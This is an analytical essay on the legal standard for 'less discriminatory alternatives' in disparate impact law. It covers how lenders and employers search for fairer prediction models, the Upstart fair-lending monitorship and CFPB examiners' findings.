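Congress tied the concept of an alternative to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. It had no reason to choose that date if it accepted what the decision said about alternatives, which suggests that it rejected the decision on this point. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. It says that Congress overrode the decision's treatment of the employer's burden and accepted the existing concept of an alternative, but it does not explain the date. In *Allen*, the Seventh Circuit read the Act as rejecting *Wards Cove* on alternatives and took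 its rule from *Albemarle*.

That reply gives plaintiffs limited help. The Seventh Circuit looked to *Albemarle* but still required substantially equal validity and considered cost, citing the *Watson* plurality. In *Jones*, the First Circuit asked whether the alternative would have met the department's needs equally well, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) used the phrase "equally valid" in *Ricci*. The Office's comparison of the alternative with the employer's practice is therefore close to existing case law.

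The Office's rule departs from disparate impact law by letting the employer win any reasonable dispute. Judges and juries normally resolve such disputes in favor of the side with the better evidence. *Jones* went to trial because the experts disagreed, but under the Office's rule that disagreement would have ended the case in favor of the city, the employer.

The idea that refusing an alternative matters only as evidence of motive is also hard to reconcile with *Jones*. The First Circuit rejected the view that an employer "refuses" an alternative only if it knows that the alternative would meet its needs with less disparity. The court reasoned that this would turn the third step into proof of intentional discrimination, which disparate impact claims do not require. The Office can answer that *Callais* came later, but that case interpreted a different statute, the Voting Rights Act, which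 has no provision like the one that fixes the law on alternatives as of a date in 1989.

To show that an alternative works just as well, a plaintiff also needs to know how well the current practice works. The First Circuit suggested in *Lopez* that comparing the two is often the best way to judge whether an exam is valid enough. But the Office would presume that most tests are job related, so an employer would have little reason to measure them. The plaintiff would have to produce both measurements, and the employer could reasonably dispute either.

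Federal executive agencies treat the Office's opinions as controlling, so this opinion affects which cases the EEOC pursues and which ones the Justice Department brings against state and local employers. It does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state agencies. A court may still adopt its reasoning if persuaded, and employers will probably quote it.

### Two alternatives to the same test

In the earlier example, the employer's test passes 60% of its 500 white applicants and 40% of its 500 Black applicants. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.30 with later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The rejected applicants propose two replacements for the test.

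Alternative A is just as valid and passes 55% of white and 50% of Black applicants. It costs $200 more per applicant, or $200,000 for all 1,000. If the employer hires 100 people, that adds $2,000 to the cost of each hire.

Alternative B costs the same as the current test and has pass rates of 56% and 54%, but it predicts performance slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.28. If an employer takes the top half of applicants, their average performance should exceed the whole pool's by about 0.24 standard deviations with the current test and 0.22 with B.

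Both alternatives reduce the disparity by any measure. The gap falls from 20 points to 5 with A and to 2 with B. If both were available and the employer refused them, the outcome depends on which standard applies. HUD's rule covers only housing, so the example for that row is a landlord using a similar test to choose tenants.

| Standard | Alternative A: equally valid, $200 more | Alternative B: same cost, slightly less valid |
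|---|---|---|
| Must "also serve" the employer's interest (*Albemarle*) | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| "Substantially equally valid" (Uniform Guidelines, *Allen*) | Succeeds unless the court finds the cost too high | Probably succeeds |
| Equally effective, counting cost (*Watson* plurality, *Wards Cove*) | Uncertain; fails if the cost is significant for this employer | Fails |
| "Comparably effective" (EEOC, 2023, withdrawn) | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |
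| Must serve the defendant's interests (HUD, 2013) | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| "Just as well," with no reasonable dispute (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) | Fails | Fails |

Alternative B nearly eliminates the disparity, but it is less likely than A to succeed under *Wards Cove*, which does not let a plaintiff trade a small loss of validity for a large gain in fairness. Words such as "substantially" and "comparably" still leave a judge room to make that trade without saying so.

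The table also assumes that the true correlations are known. In practice they are estimated from studies, and a study of 400 workers would estimate a correlation of 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.05. The difference between the current test and B is less than half that standard error, so a judge applying the Uniform Guidelines could reasonably treat the two as equal. Under the Justice Department's standard, the same uncertainty would hurt the applicants' case, including their case for A. Even if A cost nothing extra and its study produced exactly 0.30, the employer could argue that the true figure might be 0.25.

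## Why a prediction model usually has alternatives, and how they are found

A worker who challenges a hiring test usually has to find another test that somebody has already designed. With a prediction model, the data and software that produced it could have produced thousands of others. A credit model, for example, is a formula that a computer fits to the records of past borrowers. A small change in the records, the inputs or the settings gives a different formula. Many of these formulas predict repayment about equally well but would approve different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

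### When two models count as equally good

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat two models as equivalent if their performance on the same test data differs by no more than a threshold, ε. Performance can mean accuracy or whatever else the developer trained the model to maximize. Let P(m) be the performance of a model m, and D(m) the gap between two groups' selection rates. Then m is a less discriminatory alternative to the baseline model b if

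|P(m) − P(b)| ≤ ε and D(m) < D(b).

A model that beats the baseline by more than ε and also has a smaller gap is an even better alternative.

Choosing ε, the performance loss allowed in an alternative model, raises the same dispute as the legal standards for effectiveness. Setting it at zero is close to the Justice Department's "just as well," and a small positive number is close to the Uniform Guidelines' "substantially equally valid." No statute or regulation sets ε, so lenders choose their own. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. A few described searches that accept a performance loss of 1% or 2%. Others worked with modelers who would accept none. One said that modelers often call a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks good payers above bad ones, meaningful. Some interviewees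 found it inconsistent to refuse such small losses, since lenders may let a model already in use get 2.5% or 5% worse before they retrain it.

Very small differences in accuracy are also hard to measure. If two models disagree about 10% of the 2,000 people in a test set, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.10 / 2,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. A lender that sets ε at zero will reject many candidate models over differences that could be due to chance.

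### An example with two groups

A lender has 200 applicants, 100 in each of two groups, and 50 people in each group would repay a loan. Model A approves 50 good payers and 10 bad payers in the first group, and 20 good payers and no bad payers in the second. Its mistakes are 10 bad loans in the first group and 30 good payers turned away in the second. Model B approves 40 good payers and 10 bad payers in each group, so it makes 20 mistakes in each.

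Both models classify 160 of the 200 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 80%. But model A approves 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, while model B approves 50% of both. If accuracy is the measure, B is an alternative to A even when ε is zero.

The lender may not care about accuracy, though. B approves 20 bad payers, compared with 10 for A. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default. If each good loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $3,000, A earns $40,000 and B earns $20,000. The lender could fairly say that B does not serve its purpose as well.

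A third model, C, approves 35 good payers and 5 bad ones in each group. It also makes 40 mistakes and approves the same total numbers of good and bad payers as A.

| Model | Approved in first group | Approved in second group | Mistakes | Approval rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 good, 10 bad | 20 good, 0 bad | 40 | 60% and 20% | $40,000 |
| B | 40 good, 10 bad | 40 good, 10 bad | 40 | 50% and 50% | $20,000 |
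| C | 35 good, 5 bad | 35 good, 5 bad | 40 | 40% and 40% | $40,000 |

C is an alternative to A by either measure, so a plaintiff who found only B might lose a case they would have won with C. But C approves 20 fewer people in the first group than A does, and 15 of those 20 are good payers.

### Why such models exist

Different models can be equally accurate because they can make the same number of mistakes about different people. There are more than 10⁴² ways to spread 40 mistakes over 200 applicants. Real models could not produce most of these patterns, because a model can treat two applicants differently only if their records differ.

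Training usually involves some randomness, such as which records the model learns from, so ordinary training produces a wide range of models. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues measured this effect with public data on incomes, employment and mortgages. They drew samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models of the same type on each, varying only the random parts of the training. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5.

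The main exception was random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on the mortgage data. The random forest with the smallest gap could be about 5% less accurate. The paper also warns that lenders often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records. More data should make retrained models more alike, which leaves less to gain from retraining.

A developer who chooses a model for its accuracy alone is unlikely to pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. Black and colleagues therefore argued in 2024 that a less discriminatory model almost always exists, and cited one that an independent monitor found for the online lender Upstart. They don't claim that the improvement will be large. If the baseline model is already very accurate, it makes few mistakes that another model could shift between groups. Developers also can't tell in advance which changes will help most,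 and a thorough search may cost more than they are willing to spend.

### How a search works

The developer first divides the records into one set for training candidate models, one for comparing them, and one that stays unused until the end.

The developer then creates candidates by varying the choices behind the baseline. One candidate might leave out the length of an applicant's credit history, and another might add rent payments. A third might predict default within one year instead of two. The developer can also fill in missing data differently or change technical settings, such as the number of steps allowed in a decision tree. Developers already try many such variations when they look for the most accurate model. To search for less discriminatory alternatives, they also measure the gap in selection rates for each variation.

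To fill in that column, the developer has to know or estimate which group each person belongs to. Many lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method the CFPB described in a white paper. Performance is difficult to measure too, because a lender doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, suggest looking at how rejected applicants handled their other debts, or the same kind of loan from a competitor. The most reliable method they propose is to approve a small random sample of rejected applicants and see who repays.

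The developer discards every candidate that performs worse than the baseline by more than ε and chooses the remaining one with the smallest gap. Finally, the developer measures that model's performance and gap again on the untouched records.

Most lenders do much less than this. In the 2026 interviews by Black and colleagues, the most common method was to remove one input at a time and retrain. With 50 inputs, that gives only 50 candidates. Removing one input also tends to change a complex model little, because the remaining inputs often carry much of the same information. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. A few interviewees described training thousands of candidates with different designs.

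The type of model can also vary. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls a search within one type "vertical" and recommends also comparing different types, such as decision trees and logistic regression.

### When to stop searching

Lenders object that a search could go on forever, since one more model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule for a developer who keeps retraining in the same way. The developer decides how much the gap would have to shrink to justify the cost of one more model, and stops when the expected reduction is smaller than that.

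The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The developer knows neither number but can put a ceiling on both. The improvement cannot exceed the best gap found so far, because a gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of beating the best one is no more than

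1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

After 61 models, another model should reduce the best gap so far by no more than about 11% on average. If that gap is 5 points, the ceiling is 0.56 points. After 1,001 models, the ceiling for the same gap is about 0.05 points. The formula is cautious because it allows the developer to check the results after every model and stop at any time.

In the paper's experiments, the true expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. A developer following the rule would typically have continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and sometimes even longer. The extra training added little expense because each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but a lender's models would cost more.

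A developer could show the result to a court as evidence of a reasonable search, but it would cover only the procedure the developer repeated. A plaintiff could still argue that different inputs or another type of model would have done better.

### Searching by optimization

Retraining finds only what chance turns up. Gillis and colleagues search directly for the least discriminatory linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and approves everyone whose total reaches a cutoff. A computer chooses the weights to

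minimize D(m)

subject to FNR(m) ≤ FNR(b) + ε₁ and FPR(m) ≤ FPR(b) + ε₂.

FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of good payers the model rejects. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of bad payers it approves. The method limits each rate separately because a lender's profit depends on both. In the earlier example, model C would pass, but model B would fail because it raises the false positive rate from 10% to 20%.

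The calculation uses a yes-or-no variable to record whether the model makes a mistake about each applicant. Most fairness software replaces these exact counts with approximations that are easier to minimize, so it can miss an alternative. Gillis and colleagues keep the exact counts and use a solver that rules out large sets of possible weights at once. As it runs, the solver reports the smallest gap found so far and a lower bound on the gap for any linear model. When the two numbers are equal, the search ends, and the developer has either a better model or proof that no linear model does better on those data.

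The paper tested the method on three public datasets: 10,459 credit files from the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German loan applicants, and 32,561 people whose incomes the models predicted. The German and income audits compared men with women, while the FICO audits compared people with short and long credit records. Length of credit record is not a protected trait, though lenders sometimes use it as a stand-in for one. For each dataset, the researchers built a logistic regression and a random forest as baselines. They audited each model under normal conditions, after the lender had tightened its standards, and in a market with fewer good payers, for 18 audits in total.

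They found an alternative in all 18, and in 14 the solver proved that it had found the best linear model. In one FICO audit, the alternative reduced the gap from 13.9 points to 3.3, the false negative rate from 52.3% to 50.9%, and the false positive rate from 9.6% to 8.6%.

The perfect score overstates the result, because the solver fitted each alternative to the same records on which it then beat the baseline. The German audits used only about 200 people, and in five of the six, the alternative approved every good payer, which suggests that it had partly memorized the records. The gains held up on new records in 15 of the 18 audits, which is a better measure. The paper also let the alternatives to random forests have slightly higher error rates. Without that allowance, it would have found no linear alternative to the random forest in the German data.

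In these audits, D(m) was the gap in false negative rates. The method can instead minimize the gap in selection rates, which courts usually look at. Closing the gap in false negative rates does not necessarily close the gap in selection rates. In the income data there was little disparity to reduce, since five of the six baselines had gaps below 1 point.

### Gains that disappear on new data

Choosing the best of many candidate models makes the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the developer measures each on a different sample with 500 people per group. The standard error of each measurement is about 3 points, so the lowest measured gap would probably be about 2 points by luck alone. On the next applicants, that model's gap would still be 10. The exaggeration is smaller if the developer tests every model on the same people, because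 luck then affects all the measurements similarly.

Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Yasmine Hall named this problem "D-hacking" in a 2024 paper. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) write in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a rule letting companies report improvements on their training data would invite manipulation. A company could report a large reduction in disparity that did not carry over to actual applicants.

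Plaintiffs can make the same mistake. A plaintiff sues after the lender has used its model, and can look for an alternative that would have had a smaller gap among those particular applicants. Laufer and colleagues point out that one will almost always exist in hindsight, even if the lender could not have found it beforehand. Judging the alternative only on the lender's original data doesn't solve the problem, because a plaintiff could then offer a model that had memorized those data and would predict poorly for anyone else. Laufer and colleagues propose asking whether the lender searched reasonably, given the information it had. A plaintiff could still argue that the lender's data did not resemble its applicants.

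The paper tested whether a simple search could find models with smaller gaps that persisted on other records. For each type of model, the researchers trained 10,000 versions on the income data and on the German loan data. They repeatedly drew up to 100 of these, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and measured that model's gap on another set. In the income data, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's, and the chosen logistic regression had a gap 1.7 points smaller. For random forests, the reduction was 1 point or less, but performance also improved. In the German data, which had few people and little initial disparity, the search produced no reliable reduction.

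Even when the search worked, it often missed the best candidate. In the income data, the chosen decision tree had the smallest gap on new records 73% of the time, but the chosen random forest did only 30% to 37% of the time. In the German data the figure was below 2%, hardly better than picking one of the 100 at random. A developer who searches in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. The paper warns against punishing developers for this. Such punishment is a real risk under Title VII if a court treats the rejected model as an alternative that the employer refused.

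These are small experiments on old teaching datasets. All three studies described here use the income data, and two use the German data. The results support the claim that searching can work, but they are weak evidence of how much a large lender would gain.

### How far a gap can fall

When two groups repay at different rates, even a perfect model approves them at different rates. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group are good payers and 40 of 100 in the other. A perfect model approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. To equalize the rates, it would have to reject 20 good payers in the first group, approve 20 bad ones in the second, or do some of each. Each option makes 20 mistakes among 200 people, so the highest possible accuracy with equal approval rates is 90%.

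Laufer and colleagues prove this result for groups of any size and for lenders that care more about one kind of mistake. If the baseline's accuracy is below a threshold, which is 90% in this example, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no gap. Above the threshold, any set of decisions at least as accurate as the baseline must leave some gap. For example, a baseline with 95% accuracy makes 10 mistakes, and an alternative that also makes 10 can reduce the gap from 20 points to 10 but no further.

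A lender could cite this result to argue that its disparity is unavoidable, but few models are accurate enough for the limit to matter. The result doesn't help plaintiffs much either. It assumes that whoever makes the decisions knows who will repay and which group each person belongs to, but a lender using a real model knows neither for certain.

The paper also proves that deciding whether an alternative exists is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even if the developer knows each type of applicant's exact chance of repaying, though with that knowledge a fast method can come very close to the smallest possible gap. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which is why Gillis and colleagues could often finish an audit within minutes. A lender may be right that finding the best model is impractical, but that does not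 excuse it from looking for one better than its current model.

### Alternatives that hurt borrowers

Under the legal definition, an alternative must serve the defendant's purpose but need not be good for the applicants, who can ruin their credit by defaulting on a loan. Laufer and colleagues prove that an alternative can satisfy the lender, reduce the disparity and still leave consumers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group.

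Models A and B illustrate this. If a lender charges enough interest for one good loan to cover one default, it earns the same from both models, since 70 − 10 and 80 − 20 are both 60. B is therefore an alternative to A. But if a default harms a borrower three times as much as a successful loan helps one, B is worse for the second group than A, even though it gives that group more loans. In that group, A helps 20 people and harms nobody, for a score of 20, while B helps 40 and harms 10, for a score of 40 − 30 = 10.

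A developer can avoid such models by adding a limit on harm to borrowers, even without knowing exactly how much a default harms them. The score changes in a straight line as the weight on defaults changes, so an alternative that improves on the baseline both when a default counts as much as a good loan and when it counts three times as much also improves on it at every weight in between.

### Equal approval rates or equal accuracy

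Caro and Nelson object to measuring discrimination by approval rates alone. They imagine a lender that has no credit history for many applicants in one group and uses a scoring machine that equalizes approval rates by deciding those applicants' cases with a weighted coin flip. This closes the gap, but good payers in that group now depend on luck, while good payers in the other group get loans because they are likely to repay. The example is hypothetical, but Caro and Nelson cite evidence that credit scores are noisier for minority borrowers, who tend to have shorter or thinner credit records.

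Equal approval rates and equal accuracy are both possible in the earlier example, because half of each group would repay. They conflict when the groups repay at different rates. Take the groups in which 60% and 40% are good payers, and suppose that a model approves a share t of good payers and a share f of bad payers in both groups. The approval rates are equal only if

0.6t + 0.4f = 0.4t + 0.6f,

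which means t = f. The model would have to approve good and bad payers equally often, so it would be useless. Any useful model must have unequal approval rates or unequal error rates.

Caro and Nelson propose that regulators limit a weighted sum of the two disparities and allow more disparity when a model performs better overall:

α × (gap in approval rates) + β × (gaps in accuracy) ≤ A + γ × (performance).

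The regulator would choose the weights α, β and γ and the starting allowance A, so a lender could check a model before using it. Some models with unequal approval rates would become acceptable because they identify good payers more evenly across groups. The demonstration of this uses simulated data, so it illustrates the rule but cannot show how often the rule would matter.

They find support for the proposal in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose stated purpose is to make credit equally available to "credit-worthy" customers. But disparate impact law has always compared selection rates, and the proposal gives regulators no principled way to choose the weights. A lender could also use it to defend a large gap in approvals by arguing that its errors are evenly spread.

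A newer statistical paper, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), applies a stricter accuracy requirement, under which an alternative must be at least as accurate as the baseline for each group separately. Neither B nor C qualifies, because each makes 20 mistakes in the first group, where A makes 10. The paper offers a way to test, from a limited sample, whether any alternative exists. The test assumes that there is no alternative unless the sample provides enough evidence of one, so a sample too small to settle the question favors the lender.

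## What searches of real lending models found

Experiments on public data can't show how a search would go inside a company that uses its own records and has to satisfy investors. The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an online platform that assesses personal loan applicants for banks and investors. CFPB examiners have also looked for alternatives to lenders' models, but the agency published almost no figures.

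### Why Upstart accepted a monitor

Upstart's model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, found that a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year, $30,000 loan than a similar graduate of New York University (NCLC, *Appendix B Examples of Discrimination*, 2025). Upstart disputed the finding, and five senators wrote to the company about its use of education data.

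On December 1, 2020, Upstart signed an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. The agreement (NAACP LDF, 2020) appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor to test the model for discrimination. Relman Colfax worked with Sentrana, a machine learning company, and with Bernard Siskin of BLDS, one of the consultancies now suing the CFPB. The law firm could recommend changes but not impose them.

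Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by students' average SAT and ACT scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its reports don't show whether these changes reduced any disparity.

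### The gap for Black applicants

Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early. Other software turns the prediction into an interest rate, and Upstart rejects the applicant if the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of four reports, applied this process to people who sought loans in the first quarter of 2021. The monitor left out anyone who met no lender's own minimum requirements, since the model had not rejected them. It assigned everyone else the same loan amount and term. Upstart supplied estimates of each person's race, based on surnames and addresses.

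The monitor compared approval rates between groups and searched for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. The ratio of Black to white applicants' approval rates was below 0.90. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. The exact figures are confidential. The monitor found the same pattern for Black applicants in data from the third quarter of 2021, and Upstart's own figures showed it again in early 2022.

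A threshold also keeps trivial side effects from ruling out a useful alternative. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, that 0.01 drop could rule out the new model.

### The alternatives

The monitor's team built a copy of the model and used optimization software to try many subsets of its inputs, adjusting the technical settings and retraining the model for each one. The team would not recommend a candidate that created a new disparity below 0.90 for another group or significantly worsened an existing one.

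Relman Colfax (2022) focused on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measures model performance with a confidential error score that reflects both defaults and early repayments, and a lower score is better.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher, by a confidential amount | At least 0.90 |
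| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Their expected annual return | 0.45 percentage points less | 1.27 percentage points less |

The monitor singled out Model 4 for bringing every group up to 0.90, which suggests that Model 2 left Black applicants below it. Without the ratios, an outsider can't tell how much disparity Model 2 would have removed in exchange for its 3.6% drop in performance.

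That cost is also uncertain. The profit estimates assume that the baseline predicts every borrower's behavior correctly, so any model whose predictions differ looks worse by definition. But the baseline predicted too many defaults among people who borrowed in 2017 and early 2018. Some of the applicants it rejected would probably have been profitable, and the estimates leave that profit out.

Upstart would have gained from either model, because it collects a fee for each loan an applicant accepts. Its lenders and investors would have borne the direct loss, and they might have taken their money elsewhere if the loans kept underperforming.

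The monitor also checked whether the alternatives would lend to people who could not repay. Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as the baseline. Model 4 missed slightly more of them but wrongly flagged fewer people who would have repaid.

### The uncertainty interval

To decide whether Model 2 was good enough, the monitor had to choose ε, the performance loss it would accept. It based the choice on how precisely Upstart could measure its own model's performance.

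Upstart divides its loan records into parts, for example five. It trains the model on four of them, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. It reports the average of the five errors, which would differ with different test records.

The monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for this average. On similar records, the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor called these ranges uncertainty intervals, and presumed that an alternative met Upstart's needs as well as the baseline if its average error fell within the narrower one. Model 2 passed, but Model 4 would have passed only with the wider one.

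The monitor reasoned that Upstart had adopted the baseline knowing its error could easily be 10 points worse than expected, so Upstart could hardly call the same level of error unacceptable in an alternative. The monitor compared this reasoning to employers' practice of treating test scores within a narrow band as ties, which courts have accepted.

The monitor also tested an alternative on loans from different periods. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from 2014 to 2018, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. When the monitor split the newer loans into five parts, the alternative did better than the baseline on two of them. This suggests that small differences found in testing may shrink when the models are in use. The evidence is limited, because the monitor had to use a simplified baseline and had chosen the alternative's inputs using data that included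 the 2019 loans.

### Upstart's objection

Upstart argued that the method would make its models unacceptably less accurate. It said a tolerance suitable for a traditional bank would not suit Upstart, because its business depends on investors who care a great deal about accuracy. It also objected to the statistics. Upstart compares two models on the same records, measures the difference each time, and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance.

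An invented example shows why the two methods disagree:

| Test set | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 975 | 5 |
| 2 | 990 | 994 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,037 | 7 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The baseline's average has a standard error of 10, so the monitor would treat 1,005 as equivalent to 1,000. But the alternative is worse on all five test sets, by an average of 5 with a standard error of only about 0.5. Upstart would therefore conclude that the alternative is less accurate.

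Upstart has the better statistical argument. A difficult set of records raises both models' errors, and comparing the models on the same records cancels out the shared increase. The monitor's argument about accepted risk has the same weakness, because if conditions turn out 10 points worse than expected, they will probably be worse for the alternative model too. Upstart will then have that loss on top of the difference between the models.

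But Upstart's test shows only that a difference exists, and with enough records it can detect one too small to affect anyone's profits. The monitor was trying to find out whether the difference mattered, which is closer to the legal question, but a standard error doesn't measure that either. The standard error shrinks as a lender collects more data, so a lender with four times as many records would get about half the tolerance, even if each point of error cost it just as much. The monitor's tolerance fell from 10 points to about 5 when it used the 15 test results that Upstart normally relies on. The monitor thought 5 was probably too narrow. Model 2 would still have passed, but only by 0.2 points.

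The monitor's position amounted to an ε of 10 points in this case, with no fixed number for future cases. Upstart's amounted to an ε of effectively zero. Upstart usually doesn't replace its model unless the new one is at least 1 point better, because updates cost money. This suggests it can accept a difference smaller than 1 point, but that tolerance would not have been enough to make Model 2 acceptable.

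Other lenders base ε on what a loss of accuracy means for their business, which seems better than either method. The monitor knew of some that accept a 5% fall in KS, a measure of how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. Under that rule, a lender whose model scores 0.50 would consider any alternative that scores at least 0.475. One participant in the 2026 interviews by Black and colleagues described modelers with a 0.50 model who would reject an alternative at 0.49.

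### The impasse

Upstart cooperated throughout, but the safeguards for its confidential data made the monitor's work much slower than an internal test. By the time the monitor published its results in September 2022, 21 months after the agreement, Upstart had replaced the model. The monitor therefore recommended its method for future models instead of Model 2.

The two sides then discussed the method for more than a year without agreeing, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 (Relman Colfax, 2024). Upstart had accepted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold and tests before each update. It had also developed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Upstart planned to use this method only when a ratio fell below 0.80 or the model was overpredicting defaults for a protected group. The monitor did not check how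 well the method worked.

The monitor warned that if a lender insists on equal measured performance, it will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative, and its testing could become "window-dressing." Developers choose a baseline model because it scores best on their preferred measure, so most alternatives score at least slightly worse. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

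The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart. The monitor's legal case has since weakened, because it relied partly on commentary to Regulation B that the CFPB's 2026 rule removed. The monitorship shows that an alternative to a working credit model can exist within a modest tolerance, but not that one exists at zero tolerance or that Model 2 would have done as well in use as in testing.

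### What CFPB examiners found

Banks and other lenders must let federal examiners inspect their records even if nobody has complained. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) described examinations of credit card and auto lenders. At the card lenders, examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often than white applicants and charged more when approved.

The examiners then used free, publicly available software to look for alternatives that kept each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models reviewed, they found a potential alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully with "comparable predictive performance." The lenders had not searched adequately themselves. Examiners told them to search with methods as sophisticated as their models and to record why they chose the model they used.

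Some auto lenders' models had more than 1,000 inputs. The lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much it added. They did this even for the inputs that their own analysis had linked most closely to race or another protected trait.

The examiners had access that no outside researcher gets. But the CFPB did not name the lenders, count the models, give the size of any reduction or define "comparable," so a reader can't tell whether the alternatives would have satisfied Upstart or only the monitor. The agency also refers to lenders in the plural to keep them anonymous, so a finding may concern only one company.

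The lenders had begun to carry out the instructions when the CFPB changed its policy. In a memo written before the April 2025 executive order and quoted by Black and colleagues, the CFPB ruled out bias examinations "based solely on statistical evidence." This in effect ended disparate impact reviews, which depend on statistics. The 2026 rule then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the regulation the examiners had been applying.

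This probably matters more than a small drop in lawsuits would. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed worked under the old system, and they said examinations drove their searches more than private lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review." The researchers did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and they collected their data before the rule changed, so nobody yet knows how many searches have stopped.

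### Studies by outside researchers

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, studied machine learning in consumer lending with the professors Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. In its summary of the findings, FinRegLab (2023) concluded that machine learning could make credit decisions fairer by giving lenders better tools for reducing disparities. This is consistent with the CFPB's results, since its examiners used automated tools to find less discriminatory alternatives.

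*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used a large US online lender's records to compare the profitability of its loans to different groups. The results suggested that the lender's algorithm favored Black borrowers and men, given how they repaid. If so, a more accurate model might charge Black borrowers more, so improving accuracy would not necessarily reduce the disparity. The study looked at loan prices and did not search for alternatives, so it doesn't contradict the monitor's findings on approvals at Upstart.

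### Why the results may not carry over to hiring and housing

Lenders have unusually good data. They know which borrowers defaulted and when, and Upstart's monitor could base its profit estimates on 567,000 applicants. An employer may have only a few hundred workers and their supervisors' ratings, which can be biased. The monitor wrote in 2021 that it is much harder to predict how changing a hiring test would affect its validity or disparities. A company that sells tenant screening scores may never learn which tenants paid their rent.

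The uncertainty interval would also work badly with so little data. In the earlier hiring test example, a study of 400 workers estimated the test's correlation with job performance at 0.30, with a standard error of 0.05. The monitor's method would count a test with a correlation of 0.25 as equivalent, although it is a sixth less valid.

Lenders can also reduce a disparity by making more loans, as Upstart would have done with either alternative. An employer with 26 openings or a landlord with one apartment has to turn someone else away for each person a new model adds. This makes an alternative harder to find and more likely to draw objections.

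Nobody has examined employers' models the way the CFPB examined lenders'. The EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints and has no program of routine inspections. The lack of similar findings about hiring software is therefore weak evidence that better alternatives don't exist.

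## How a plaintiff can prove a better model exists without access to the defendant's

Upstart's monitor had the company's loan records and its cooperation. A rejected applicant who sues has neither, but must still prove at the third step that a better model exists. The defendant or its vendor holds the model, the training data and the records of any discarded versions.

Researchers have proposed two ways to show that a better model exists without access to the defendant's. One uses small models to estimate how well a large model could do. The other tests whether any model can beat the defendant's on a set of real records. Both need some of the defendant's data, so their usefulness depends largely on what a plaintiff can get through discovery.

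### What discovery yields

A plaintiff can ask for the model, its scores for past applicants, the later performance of those accepted, and any versions the developer tried and discarded. The discarded versions may be the most valuable, because if one of them predicted equally well with a smaller disparity, the plaintiff has an alternative that the defendant could certainly have used.

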